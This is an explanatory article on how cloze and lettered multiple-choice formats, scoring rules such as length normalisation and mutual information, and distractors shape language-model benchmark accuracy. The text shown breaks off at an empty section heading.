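# Cloze and multiple-choice tests of language models, and how the wrong options shape the score

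## How fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions are put to a language model

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. To find out what a model knows, researchers give it exams, many of which use two formats long used in schools. In a fill-in-the-blank test, or cloze test, the test-taker restores words removed from a text. In a multiple-choice test, the test-taker picks one answer from a short list.

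These questions are popular mostly because a program can mark thousands of answers without anyone reading them. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) reports that multiple choice made up 71% of the tasks in the document OpenAI published with its GPT-4 model in 2023. It made up 79% of the tasks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, but only 32% in HELM, a broader set of tests from Stanford.

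### The parts of an item

Balepur and colleagues illustrate the formats with a simple science question: "Heat, light, and sound are all different forms of what?" The answers on offer are fuel, energy, matter and electricity. Test writers call the whole thing an item. The question is its stem and the four answers are its options. "Energy", the correct one, is the key, and the three wrong ones are distractors. (Papers on language models often write "gold answer" for the key and "choices" for the options.)

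The same question becomes a cloze item if somebody writes out the statement and takes a word away: "Heat, light and sound are all different forms of ____." A cloze item may come with a list of options or without one. A multiple-choice item cannot do without the list, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension*, a survey of reading tests for machines, build this difference into their definitions. For them a cloze task means learning a function F that recovers a missing word A from the rest of its passage C:

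A = F(C − {A})

In multiple choice, the function takes the passage, a question Q and the list of candidate answers:

Aᵢ = F(C, Q, {A₁, …, Aₙ})

The brackets contain the candidate answers as well as the question, because the test-taker is given both. Changing a distractor therefore changes the problem, even if the question stays the same.

One reason to list options is that an open blank often has more than one good answer. In *Mask and Cloze* (Matsumori, Okuoka and colleagues, 2022), 40 native English speakers each filled in one missing word in 40 sentences, and only about 41% of the 1,600 answers matched the original word. For "my own ___ of mind", 90% of people wrote "peace", but for a sentence about trying to ___ a turn on a motorcycle, only 10% wrote the original word, "negotiate". The typical answer was "make", which is also good English, so marking it wrong reflects the ambiguity of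 the blank more than the person's vocabulary.

Providing a list of options that leaves out "make" solves that problem. The test-taker also no longer has to think of "negotiate" and only has to recognize that it fits better than the other options.

### Where the two formats came from

Frederick Kelly, an educator from Nebraska, usually gets the credit for the multiple-choice test. His 1914 doctoral dissertation was about teachers' marks. According to Davidson's *A Short History of Standardised Tests*, Kelly thought that marks depended too much on who was marking and that marking took too much of a teacher's time. To solve both problems, he proposed questions with one wholly right answer, so that the marker had nothing to decide. This led to *The Kansas silent reading test* (1915), which he wrote for schoolchildren. In one exercise, the child reads the names of four animals (cow, tiger, rat,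 wolf) and draws a line around the one that is useful on the farm. A child who drew a line under "cow" instead scored nothing. Programs that mark language models can also give no credit for a right answer in the wrong form.

Some exercises on Kelly's test listed no options. Mary Ebaugh, in a chapter of Baldwin's *Studies in Experimental Education* (1920), quotes one about red, green and yellow papers. The red and green ones go on a chair, and the child says which colour is still in the hand. In every exercise, the answer was either right or wrong and needed almost no writing. Ebaugh points out that this helps because a child may understand a sentence and still be bad at putting its meaning into words. She also notes that the test took little time and that large groups could sit it at once.

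The US Army gave multiple-choice tests to large numbers of recruits in 1917, and automatic scoring, later developed with IBM, removed most of the work of marking. Balepur and colleagues describe how the format then spread to college admissions, language certificates and driving permits.

Fill-in-the-blank exercises are older than the word "cloze". Baldwin's volume also covers a sentence-completion test by a Dr. Trabue, derived from one by the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. Pupils filled each blank with any word they liked, and a marker scored each completed sentence 2, 1 or 0 according to how apt it was. This scoring allows partial credit, but it requires the human judgement that Kelly wanted to eliminate.

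Wilson Taylor introduced the cloze procedure in 1953 to measure the text rather than the reader. The more randomly deleted words readers can restore to a passage, the easier it probably is to read. The name comes from "closure", the Gestalt psychology term for the tendency to complete a familiar but broken pattern, such as a circle with a gap. Matuschak, in notes on Taylor's "Cloze Procedure" (1953), quotes Taylor's contrast with the ordinary completion exam, in which the examiner picks the missing words in advance because each one carries a fact that the pupil should know.

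The blank after "different forms of" is not a cloze deletion by that standard, because someone chose to remove the word that matters. Language model researchers use "cloze" for both kinds of deletion.

### What a language model computes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed set of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. To generate text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

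The same machinery can score a text that already exists. The probability of a two-token answer is the probability of its first token after the stem, times the probability of its second token after the stem and the first token. Products of many small numbers become unmanageably tiny, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The result is the log-likelihood:

log P(answer | stem) = log P(t₁ | stem) + log P(t₂ | stem, t₁) + …

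Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer, and the bar means "given". A log-likelihood is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text.

The way a tester can put a question also depends on how the model was trained. A *base model* has learned only to predict text. When given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, because exam papers often list questions one after another. Developers turn a base model into an *instruction-tuned model* by training it further to follow requests. A *reasoning model* has been trained to write out its reasoning, sometimes at great length, before answering.

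Some older models, called masked language models, read the text on both sides of a gap and give each candidate word a confidence value for that position, which is almost literally a cloze test. Matsumori and colleagues used models of this kind. The models behind today's chatbots generally predict from left to right, so it is convenient to put the gap at the end.

### One question, three ways of asking it

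**Cloze scoring.** The model receives the unfinished statement and no list:

```
Heat, light and sound are all different forms of
```

A program appends each option in turn and computes its log-likelihood. With invented numbers, and supposing that the model splits "electricity" into two tokens, the result might look like this:

| Option | Token probabilities | Product | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
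| energy | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| matter | 0.05 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| electricity | 0.02, 0.90 | 0.018 | −4.02 |
| fuel | 0.004 | 0.004 | −5.52 |

"Energy" has the highest value, so the program records it as the model's answer and marks the item correct, although the model wrote nothing. The four products add up to 0.472, and the remaining probability belongs to continuations that aren't on the list. One of those could be more probable than "energy" and the item would still count as correct. The distractors don't appear in the text the model reads, and they affect the result only because the key must have a higher value than each of them. Every extra token also lowers an option's total, so many testers divide by length before comparing options.

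**Letter scoring.** Now the options are part of the text:

```
Heat, light and sound are all different forms of what?
A. fuel
B. energy
C. matter
D. electricity
Answer:
```

The program compares the probabilities the model gives to four tokens, the letters A to D, and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. If the right answer is B and B has a probability of 0.85, the item is marked correct. Alternatively, the model writes a reply and the program searches it for a letter. Testers have to use this second method with reasoning models, which write at length before giving a letter, and with any model whose owner supplies text but no probabilities.

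Letter scoring lets the model compare the options with each other before it picks one. The model also has to connect "B" with "energy", a small skill that has nothing to do with physics. According to Balepur and colleagues, researchers mostly scored options separately until a 2023 paper by Robinson and Wingate showed that listing them all in the prompt was easy to score and closer to how people take exams.

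**Free response.** The model receives the question and has to come up with the answer:

```
Heat, light and sound are all different forms of what?
Reply in a few words.
```

The model replies with text, such as "Energy" or "They are all forms of energy." A program that accepts only the exact string "energy" would mark the second reply wrong, so testers need a more forgiving comparison. One is answer matching, in which a second model judges whether the reply means the same as a reference answer. This method uses no distractors. Some items can't be used this way because, as Balepur and colleagues point out, a stem such as "Which of these best…" makes no sense without the options.

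### Accuracy, and what guessing is worth

Accuracy is the share of items that a model answers correctly. With k options and one correct option per item, random guessing gets 1/k of the items right on average. This chance level is 25% for four options and 10% for ten, so an accuracy of 30% is slightly above chance on a four-option test but three times the chance level on a ten-option test.

A simple correction puts both on the same scale. Suppose a test-taker knows the answer to a share p of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. Accuracy A is then p + (1 − p)/k, and solving for p gives the chance-corrected accuracy:

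p = (kA − 1)/(k − 1)

The corrected score is 0 at the chance level, 1 for a perfect score, and negative for a model that does worse than guessing. An accuracy of 70% gives a corrected score of (4 × 0.7 − 1)/3 = 0.60 with four options and (10 × 0.7 − 1)/9 ≈ 0.67 with ten. Conversely, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random will score, on average, 70% on the four-option test and 64% on the ten-option one. That six-point gap comes entirely from the number of options.

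Some exams deduct points for wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses 1/(k − 1) of a point and the test-taker leaves nothing blank, the average score per item equals the corrected accuracy above. These exams also let people skip a question, which gives them a reason not to guess. Balepur and colleagues would like more tests of language models to work this way. They note that such schemes are rare in human exams, partly because they make students anxious, but they think it is fine to stress a model.

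The correction makes the doubtful assumption that a test-taker either knows the answer or has no idea. A model that never knows the answer but can always rule out two of the four options will guess between the other two and score 50% on average. The formula converts this to 33%, as if the model knew a third of the answers. Whether a model can rule out two options depends on how implausible they are, but the formula accounts only for the number of wrong options, not their content.

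### What the score is a score of

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability (the "construct") that people take it to measure, such as reading comprehension or knowledge of physics. A test can be cheap to run and perfectly consistent but still have little construct validity.

Ebaugh made this complaint in 1920, without using the term. The Kansas test combined speed and comprehension in a single mark, so nobody could tell whether a child with a low score read slowly or understood little. The sentence-completion test had a worse problem, because psychologists disagreed about what it measured. Its author called it an index of language ability, Ebbinghaus had considered his version a real test of intelligence, and others thought it measured association, memory or imagination. Balepur and colleagues cite a more recent case, a 2013 study by Ozuru and others, in which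 people who already knew more about a passage's subject scored higher on multiple-choice questions about it. Those scores overstated how well people had understood what they read.

A language model may choose "energy" because it has learned some physics, or because the phrase "forms of energy" is so common in its training text that the word follows almost automatically. One correct answer can't distinguish between these explanations, and how much evidence it provides depends on the distractors. If they are "Tuesday", "Belgium" and "cheese", the model needs hardly any science to answer correctly. It needs some knowledge of heat, light and sound when the distractors are "radiation", "vibration" and "waves", because each of these suits some of the three but not all.

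A model's accuracy may well differ between two versions of a question that have the same stem and correct answer but different wrong options. Any such score depends on the model, the stem and the wrong options, and it is hard to tell how much the wrong options contribute.

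## Turning probabilities into a choice among answers

Cloze scoring gives each option a total log-likelihood, which the program may adjust before it picks the option with the highest score. The choice of adjustment matters a lot, because dividing each total by the option's length, for example, can turn a right answer into a wrong one even though the model, stem and options stay the same.

### Five rules and one example

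Let ℓ(a) stand for log P(a | x), the log-likelihood of option a after stem x. Testers use this number as it stands or apply one of four corrections:

| Rule | Score of option a |
|---|---|
| Raw sum | ℓ(a) |
| Per token | ℓ(a) / number of tokens in a |
| Per character | ℓ(a) / number of characters in a |
| Per byte | ℓ(a) / number of bytes in a |
| Pointwise mutual information | ℓ(a) − log P(a \| u) |

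In the last row, u is a neutral prompt, such as the word "Answer:" with no question before it.

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), a paper on testing base models, explains that the raw sum can favour short options, so the three averages all correct for length. Mutual information instead corrects for the high probability a model gives some phrases whatever the question is.

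Suppose the stem is "A source of electricity that burns no fuel is", and the options are "Solar" (the key) and "Natural gas". With invented numbers:

| | Solar | Natural gas | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | −2.0 | −2.1 | Solar |
| Per token (1 and 2 tokens) | −2.0 | −1.05 | Natural gas |
| Per character (5 and 11 characters) | −0.40 | −0.19 | Natural gas |
| Log-likelihood after the neutral prompt | −6.0 | −4.5 | |
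| Mutual information | 4.0 | 2.4 | Solar |

"Natural gas" has the highest per-token average because its second token is very probable given the first. If "Natural" has a log-likelihood of −2.0, "gas" adds only −0.1, since few other words are likely to follow. A predictable ending raises an option's average, even though that predictability has nothing to do with electricity.

This happens with real models too. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) tests whether models prefer the singular or the plural form of a verb. For some verbs, the singular took two tokens and the plural took one. After the early stages of training, the singular's average over its two tokens was always higher than the plural's value, whatever the subject of the sentence. The paper concludes that averaging by token appears to be "too strong".

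Mutual information is easier to read as a ratio. The stem makes "Solar" about 55 times as probable as it was after the neutral prompt (e to the power 4.0), but "Natural gas" only about 11 times as probable. "Natural gas" is a common phrase, so it has a higher probability even without the stem, and the subtraction removes that advantage.

This does not prove that mutual information is the better rule. If a stem whose right answer was natural gas had produced the same numbers, both averages would have picked the right answer and the other two rules would have picked a wrong one.

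### Letters and bytes

Some testers divide by characters rather than tokens because the number of tokens depends on how a particular model splits text. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing base models, find this argument weak, since the options are compared only with each other, within one model. They also object that dividing by characters favours "yes" over "no", because "yes" has three letters and "no" has two. A model that gives "no" a probability of 0.52 and "yes" 0.48 therefore answers "yes".

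Dividing an answer's log-likelihood by its number of bytes, the units in which computers store text, makes the score depend on the writing system. A Latin letter takes one byte and a Khmer character typically takes three, according to *Apples to Apples?* (2026). If two models give equivalent sentences in English and Khmer the same probability, the Khmer one gets the better per-byte score because its log-likelihood is spread over more bytes. This matters less when a program only compares the options within one item. If every option consists of three-byte characters, dividing by bytes instead of characters shrinks all the scores by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The order can change when one option contains a Latin brand name or a number.

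### Many names for the right answer

Besides length, other wordings of the same answer can affect an option's score. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) discusses a question about what a man should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A person can easily see that only the whirlpool bath would work. But a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and "bathtub" is a much more common way to finish the sentence. Probability that goes to "bathtub" is not available to "whirlpool bath", which can then lose to "puddle".

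Different wordings of the same answer split its probability, and the test lists only one of them. This is called surface form competition. Holtzman and colleagues give an example with GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, it gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", the same model gave "Canada" the higher probability.

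The wording of a distractor can matter as much as its meaning. A right answer with six names splits its probability among them, so it can score lower than a wrong answer with one standard name. An old-fashioned phrase may also be improbable because of its style, whether or not it is true.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed mutual information as the remedy. The reason it might work comes from a standard identity:

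P(a | x) / P(a) = P(x | a) / P(x)

P(x) is the same for every option, so ranking options by mutual information gives the same order as ranking them by how probable each one makes the stem. Every option is now scored on the same words, so "bathtub" no longer takes probability from "whirlpool bath". In practice, they found that estimates of P(a) with no context varied wildly, so they estimated it after a short, neutral prompt suited to the task. For "The bar closed because", that prompt was just "because".

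They tested the rule on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes, using 16 sets of questions. Depending on the model, mutual information had the best accuracy, or tied for it, on 62.5% to 87% of the sets. The differences were sometimes large. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, the largest GPT-3 model scored 33.2% with the raw sum, 43.8% with the per-token average and 58.0% with mutual information.

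On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the right continuation of a passage, the methods ranked differently. The per-token average scored 77.2%, the raw sum 57.6% and mutual information 53.5%. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the distractors, which GPT-2 wrote and which tend to be on topic but odd even when read without the passage. That oddness helps identify the right answer, but mutual information removes this signal by subtracting each option's own log-likelihood.

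They also had a theory about why averaging by token works. Tokenizers tend to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally frequent, so an option's length in tokens may roughly indicate how improbable it is without the question. On this view, the average is a crude form of mutual information. The estimate fails in the solar example because the longer option is the more common phrase.

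### Does the competition explain the result?

To show that competition between wordings caused the problem, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA, a test of cause and effect. In the original, the prompt is "The bar closed because" and the program compares the endings "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". The flipped version has two prompts, "It was crowded so" and "It was 3 AM so", and the program scores the same ending, "the bar closed", after each, so different wordings can't compete.

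The experiment worked for this item, as GPT-3 scored the crowd higher in the original and the late hour higher in the flipped version. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" hardly changed the meaning, but it lowered the log-likelihood from about −16 to about −20 in the original. In the flipped version, the log-likelihood stayed at about −12.

The totals are less convincing. Holtzman and colleagues say that the raw sum does better on the flipped questions, but their own figures show a gain for only four of the eight models, with one tie and three losses. The largest model fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. They also stress that all the scoring rules gave identical results on the flipped test, but rules that adjust for the ending can't change the result when the ending is always the same. Flipping may also make the sentences less natural, which is their explanation for why mutual information did worse on the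 flipped version. That could have hidden a benefit for the raw sum, so the experiment doesn't settle how much of the problem is competition.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, went at the question more directly. They added up the probabilities of all the listed options:

M = P(a₁ | x) + P(a₂ | x) + … + P(aₖ | x)

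Unlisted synonyms can have taken at most the remainder, 1 − M. So if

1 − M < P(best option) − P(second-best option)

then competition can't have changed the answer, even if the whole remainder belongs to synonyms of the runner-up. In their example the whirlpool bath has a probability of 0.55 and the puddle 0.35. The missing 0.10 could raise the puddle to 0.45 at most, which isn't enough. The solar example is far from safe by this standard. The two options have probabilities of about 0.135 and 0.122, so 0.74 is unaccounted for and the gap is only 0.013.

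If competition were the main cause of models' errors, raising M should raise accuracy. An easy way to raise M is to show the model the options in the prompt, along with a solved example or two. Wiegreffe and colleagues did this with six models, from GPT-3 base models to instruction-tuned ones such as FLAN-T5, on OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects).

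M rose for every model, to nearly 100% when the options had letters, but accuracy did not reliably rise with it. The two rose together for FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, the strongest GPT-3 model in the study. For two of the base models, curie and OPT 30B, accuracy was highest when M was lowest. On MMLU, showing the models the list of options without the question raised M from 0% to 67% on average but changed accuracy by only about 6 points. Adding the question raised M by another 3 points and accuracy by about 12.

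This is fairly strong evidence against the simple version of the theory. Listing the options shows the model which strings are acceptable, and the question helps it choose among them. The result doesn't show that competition is harmless when the options are hidden, because showing them also changes the task, and some base models do badly on the new task.

The mutual information correction still helped in these experiments whenever the prompt left out the options. It may do so mostly by cancelling the general advantage of common phrases, whether or not those phrases have few synonyms. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that it also introduces a bias, because an option that would be a good answer to many different questions has a high probability after the neutral prompt, and the correction lowers its score as a result. The correction generally lowered accuracy for the two strongest models,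 which did best when the prompt listed the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommended leaving the options out of the prompt and normalising the probabilities for base models, and using a lettered list and uncorrected probabilities for instruction-tuned models.

### The rules in use

Testers now use cloze scoring mainly for base models, especially small or partly trained ones that can't yet cope with lettered options. Gu and colleagues compared four rules on 15 base models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, with the rule that OLMES prescribes for each test:

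| Test | Raw sum | Per character | Per token | Mutual information | OLMES rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 43.7 | 47.3 | 46.4 | 49.0 | Mutual information |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.6 | 67.6 | 65.3 | 68.4 | Mutual information |
| OpenBookQA | 33.0 | 42.5 | 44.2 | 54.1 | Mutual information |
| ARC-Easy | 77.0 | 78.7 | 76.5 | 70.0 | Per character |
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 61.2 | Per character |
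| MMLU | 39.5 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 42.2 | Per character |
| PIQA | 76.8 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 64.1 | Per character |
| Social IQA | 51.5 | 57.4 | 56.2 | 53.0 | Per character |
| BoolQ | 77.4 | 77.8 | 77.4 | 70.5 | Raw sum |

Gu and colleagues use mutual information for tests whose answers tend to contain unexpected words, such as "whirlpool bath". It requires a second set of probabilities for every option, so they avoid it where it has no clear advantage, as on MMLU. BoolQ has only "yes" and "no" as answers. In a tenth test, WinoGrande, the program always scores the same ending, as in the flipped bar question, so the choice of rule makes no difference.

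*Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) follows these rules test by test, but uses raw sums for BLiMP, which pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. According to *TokEval* (2026), the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program, also uses raw sums for such pairs by convention, even when the two sentences have different numbers of tokens.

*Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge written by more than 350 researchers and covering 141 language varieties, divides each answer's score by its length in bytes when it tests base models. To keep the options similar in length, it also drops pairs of answers that differ by more than 25 bytes, after adjusting for the language, wherever enough questions remain. It does this only for the questions written separately in each language. When the right and wrong answers are about equally long, the choice of divisor matters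 much less. For most uses, the paper recommends having the model write out its choice instead.

Nobody has found a rule that works best in every language. Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* (2024) looked for reliable tests in nine languages, including Chinese and Telugu, and found that no rule consistently beat the others. Sometimes one rule gave scores that rose more steadily during training, while another gave less noisy scores. In *DCAD-2000* (2025), Shen, Lai and colleagues used the same tests to compare sets of training data and concluded that the best rule depends more on the language than on the task. They recommend computing accuracy both per character and per token and taking the higher figure.

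### Choosing a rule after seeing the scores

Taking the higher of the two scores biases the result upwards. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% under both rules, and the test has 500 questions. Each measured score will typically be off by about 2.2 points. If the two errors were independent, the higher score would be about 1.3 points too high on average. The real bias is smaller, though not zero, because both rules use the same questions and their errors are correlated. It grows with every further rule the tester tries.

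The choice of scoring rule can distort comparisons between models much more than that. Gu and colleagues found that on CommonsenseQA, Llama3-8B beats OLMo-7B-0424 by 10.7 points when scores are divided by answer length in characters, but trails it by half a point when answers are scored by mutual information. Someone promoting either model could pick a respectable rule and accurately report that their model is ahead.

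Gu and colleagues also looked at scores before choosing their rules, and they used the same questions as their standard. Their procedure is easier to defend because they applied one rule per test to all models and required a reason for each rule besides the score. They rejected dividing by the number of characters on BoolQ, although it gave a slightly higher average, because the gain came from the extra letter in "yes". Their rules make scores comparable across models and lower them only slightly compared with giving each model its best rule. The loss on any test was at most 1.1 points, averaged over the models, and the largest loss for a single model was 4.7 points, for OLMo-1B on BoolQ.

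Hugging Face's team also chose a scoring rule by hand, but looked for one whose scores rose during training, varied little between repeated runs and ranked models consistently. None of these criteria favours a particular model, so the choice is less open to abuse than picking the rule with the highest score. A rule could still meet all three criteria while rewarding the wrong thing, such as predictable endings.

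Even a carefully chosen rule can go out of date. On ARC-Challenge, mutual information was best for ten of the 15 models, but the four with the highest scores did at least as well with division by the number of characters. A standard based on weaker models may therefore slightly underrate stronger ones. It is safest to fix the rule in advance, using other questions or models, and to publish results from the alternatives alongside. *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) does part of this by reporting normalised and raw accuracy separately, which takes almost no extra computation because both come from the same log-likelihoods.

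## The same question with and without lettered options

The choice of scoring rule can change a model's accuracy by ten points or more, but listing the options in the prompt can change it by much more. Borchmann (2024, *In Case You Missed It*) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The model scored 64% by cloze scoring and 93% by letter scoring on the same questions. Listing the options can also lower the score. On HellaSwag, the passage-continuation test, some models do well by cloze scoring but no better than random guessing by letter scoring.

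### Tying a letter to its option

As in the energy question, a model that answers by letter must also match the right option to its label. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, named this skill symbol binding and showed that some models hardly had it. When they gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, it chose A. It still chose A after they reversed the list, which made A French beans.

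To measure symbol binding, the researchers tested the model on each question with the options in every possible order (24 orders for four options). The score is the share of orders in which the model chose its most frequent answer. A model that chooses the same answer in every order scores 100%, even if that answer is wrong. With four options, a model that always chooses the letter A scores 25%, because each answer is listed first in a quarter of the orders.

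On 100 questions from OpenBookQA, GPT-2 scored close to 25%. GPT-3 did better, and two models that OpenAI had made from GPT-3 scored about twice as high as GPT-3 itself. One was Codex, with extra training on computer code, and the other was InstructGPT, with extra training to follow requests. Robinson and colleagues then compared accuracy in the two formats, in per cent:

| Model | Test | Best cloze rule | Letters |
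|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenBookQA | 57.4 | 41.4 |
| GPT-3 | StoryCloze | 76.4 | 70.8 |
| GPT-3 | RACE-m | 57.2 | 50.2 |
| InstructGPT | OpenBookQA | 58.4 | 77.4 |
| InstructGPT | StoryCloze | 82.4 | 97.6 |
| InstructGPT | RACE-m | 66.8 | 89.6 |
| Codex | OpenBookQA | 65.6 | 83.0 |
| Codex | StoryCloze | 84.0 | 97.4 |
| Codex | RACE-m | 67.0 | 89.2 |

The extra training raised cloze scores by 1 to 10 points and letter scores by 27 to 42. GPT-3 probably already had most of the knowledge but couldn't express it as a letter, since training on code is unlikely to have taught Codex that much elementary science.

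Cloze scoring is sensitive to wording, and even to capitalization. When Robinson and colleagues randomly changed letters in the options to upper or lower case, Codex's accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points with cloze scoring but only 1.3 points with lettered options. Cloze scoring also takes more computation, because the model has to run at least once for each option, while a lettered question needs a single run.

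Training a model on multiple-choice questions does not necessarily fix weak symbol binding. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that models still favoured certain options after such training. Training them on the text of the options as well as the letters reduced the bias.

### Questions that need the other options

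Some questions make little sense when each option is considered alone. Borchmann's example is "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?", with "puppy" as an option. A puppy is the right answer if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if they are a horse and an elephant. In cloze scoring, "puppy" gets the same log-likelihood in both cases.

Cloze scoring works even less well for the option "None of the above", as Gu and colleagues point out. Whether that option is correct depends entirely on the other options, which aren't in the prompt, so its log-likelihood mostly reflects how common the phrase is.

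Borchmann had GPT-4o sort the ARC questions into those that a test-taker can answer from a single option and those that require seeing the others. It put 31% of ARC-Challenge and 21% of ARC-Easy in the second group. These rough counts allow an estimate of how much a model loses when it can't compare the options. If Llama 3.1 70B got 93% of the second group in ARC-Challenge right with lettered options but only guessed, at 25%, in the cloze format, its overall score would fall by 0.31 × 68, or about 21 points. The actual gap was 29 points, so at least some of it must have another cause, such as competition between different wordings of the right answer.

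### Twenty-two models in both formats

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, ran the largest direct comparison. They tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama and Mistral families, with between 0.6 and 24 billion parameters, including both base and instruction-tuned versions. For cloze scoring they divided by the number of tokens. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, when the prompt contains no worked examples:

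| Test | Random guessing | Letters | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 89.1 | 62.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | 25 | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 73.5 | 43.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| PIQA | 50 | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 58.1 | 65.6 |

Lee and colleagues explain the split by the type of task. The first five tests ask questions, often of the form "Which of the following…", where comparing the answers helps. In the last three, the model continues a situation or an unfinished text, which is close to what it learned to do in training.

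This explains why cloze scoring works well on HellaSwag, but not why letter scoring fails there. Mistral Small 24B Base scored 92.8% on ARC-Challenge by letters, so it can match letters to options. On HellaSwag it scored 25.2% by letters, about what guessing would give.

Worked examples, meaning solved questions placed before the real one, help to explain this. Here are some of the results with none and with ten:

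| Model and test | Letters, none | Letters, ten | Cloze, none | Cloze, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B Base, HellaSwag | 25.2 | 82.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3 8B Base, HellaSwag | 29.2 | 85.5 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, HellaSwag | 25.1 | 25.7 | 62.7 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3 8B Base, ARC-Challenge | 92.5 | 92.9 | 41.0 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CommonsenseQA | 51.7 | 28.7 | 39.2 | 61.4 |

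A single example raised Mistral Small's HellaSwag score from 25.2% to 74.6%. One example can't teach a model which endings are plausible, so it must have shown the model what kind of reply to give. Lee and colleagues' HellaSwag prompt lists the endings and finishes with "Completion:", without asking for a letter, so a base model could easily continue with the text of an ending. Gu and colleagues add the line "Choose the best continuation:" and five worked examples, and in their tests the stronger models did about as well on HellaSwag with letters as with cloze. The 34.4% average therefore reflects the bare prompt more than the use of letters in general.

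Examples generally helped most in the format where models had scored worse without them. Lee and colleagues stress that, even with examples, models often still scored lower in that format than in the other. That is true of many smaller models, and of cloze scoring on science questions, but Qwen3 8B Base, when given examples, scored almost nine points higher on HellaSwag with lettered options than with cloze. The instruction-tuned Mistral Small scored higher with lettered options even without examples, at 86.3% against 80.7%.

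Llama 3.2 1B showed the reverse pattern on CommonsenseQA. It scored 12 points higher with lettered options than with cloze when the prompt had no examples, but 33 points higher with cloze when the prompt had ten. The better format therefore seems to depend on the model and the prompt as well as the test.

### Choosing a format for each question

Lee and colleagues also tried to choose the format for each question. They first sorted questions by grammar, using cloze scoring if an option could complete the question to make a coherent sentence and letter scoring otherwise. They labelled 200 training questions from each test this way and trained a small classifier to label new ones. Scores were 17 points lower on OpenBookQA and 8 points lower on MMLU than when the better format was used for the whole test.

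Their second method took the labels from the models' own results. They ran each training question in both formats:

- If the model was right in only one format, they chose that format, as long as the key also had a higher probability there.
- If it was right in both, they chose the format where the top option had the bigger lead over the second. The two leads had to differ by at least 0.2.
- They threw out all other questions, including those that the model got wrong both times.

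A classifier trained on these labels raised average accuracy by 7.4 points on PIQA, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 5.7 on HellaSwag, again compared with the better single format. On the other tests, average accuracy changed by about a point or less. Labels from a majority vote of three models often worked nearly as well, though one Mistral model lost almost 20 points on WinoGrande. Lee and colleagues conclude that a fixed format often underestimates what models can do.

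However, the gains may not show any extra ability. According to the paper, the classifier receives the question, the options and "the index of the answer". If that index is the position of the correct option, and the classifier also receives it during the test, the gains could come from leaked answers. For example, if a model always picks A, the classifier could send every question whose answer is A to letter scoring, where the model will be right, and send the rest to cloze scoring.

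Llama 3.2 1B, which scores 25.1% by letters on HellaSwag, may be close to such a model. Cloze scoring gets 37.3% of the HellaSwag questions wrong, and a quarter of that is 9.3 points, close to the reported gain of 9.0. On PIQA, which has two options, cloze scoring gets 23.3% wrong, and half of that is 11.7 points, exactly the reported gain. Letter answers at chance level contain almost no information about which ending is right, so it is hard to see how a classifier without the key could use them to gain nine or twelve points, though this doesn't prove a leak. On Social IQA, which the classifier had not trained on, the average gain was only 0.07 points.

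Choosing one format for a whole test is much safer than choosing one for each question. If a model scores at chance with lettered options but far above chance with cloze, the cloze score reveals knowledge that the lettered format didn't measure, and using it is fair. If both scores are well above chance and close together, taking the higher one adds a little luck to the result, as choosing between scoring rules does. Choosing a format for each question is fair only if the chooser can't see the answer key, because otherwise the model effectively gets two attempts at each question.

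### What happens as models get stronger

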